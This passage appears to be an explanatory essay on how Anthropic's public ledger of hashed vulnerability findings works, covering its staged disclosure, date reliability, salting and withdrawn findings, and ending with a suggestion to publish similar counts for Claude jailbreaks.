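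By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes. It had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Publishing details of the rest would have exposed a lot of unpatched software.

The public sees more of each finding as the danger falls. Before the maintainers hear of a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Once they have been told, it also shows how severe the flaw is. The name of the software appears when the disclosure period ends, usually with the full file, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

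The ledger's dates are less reliable than its hashes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records, and says a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants to prove that a hash existed in August needs a copy of the ledger from August. Anthropic could remove this doubt for new batches by having an independent service timestamp each one.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed file, which do not include a separate random value. This probably matters little because each file includes a technical description and steps for reproducing the flaw, and a guesser would have to match every word. A short file would be easier to guess, so a finder who copies Anthropic's format for a one-line claim should add a random value.

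Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, which makes it harder to post many guesses and show only the good ones. About 6% of the findings that outside security firms checked were not real flaws (the firms confirmed 6,009 of 6,376). Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without that check. In November it lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

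Anthropic already publishes a running count of the flaws in other people's software that have been reported, confirmed and fixed, but withholds the dangerous details. It could do the same for jailbreaks of Claude, although the files behind any weapons findings would have to stay closed to the public permanently.
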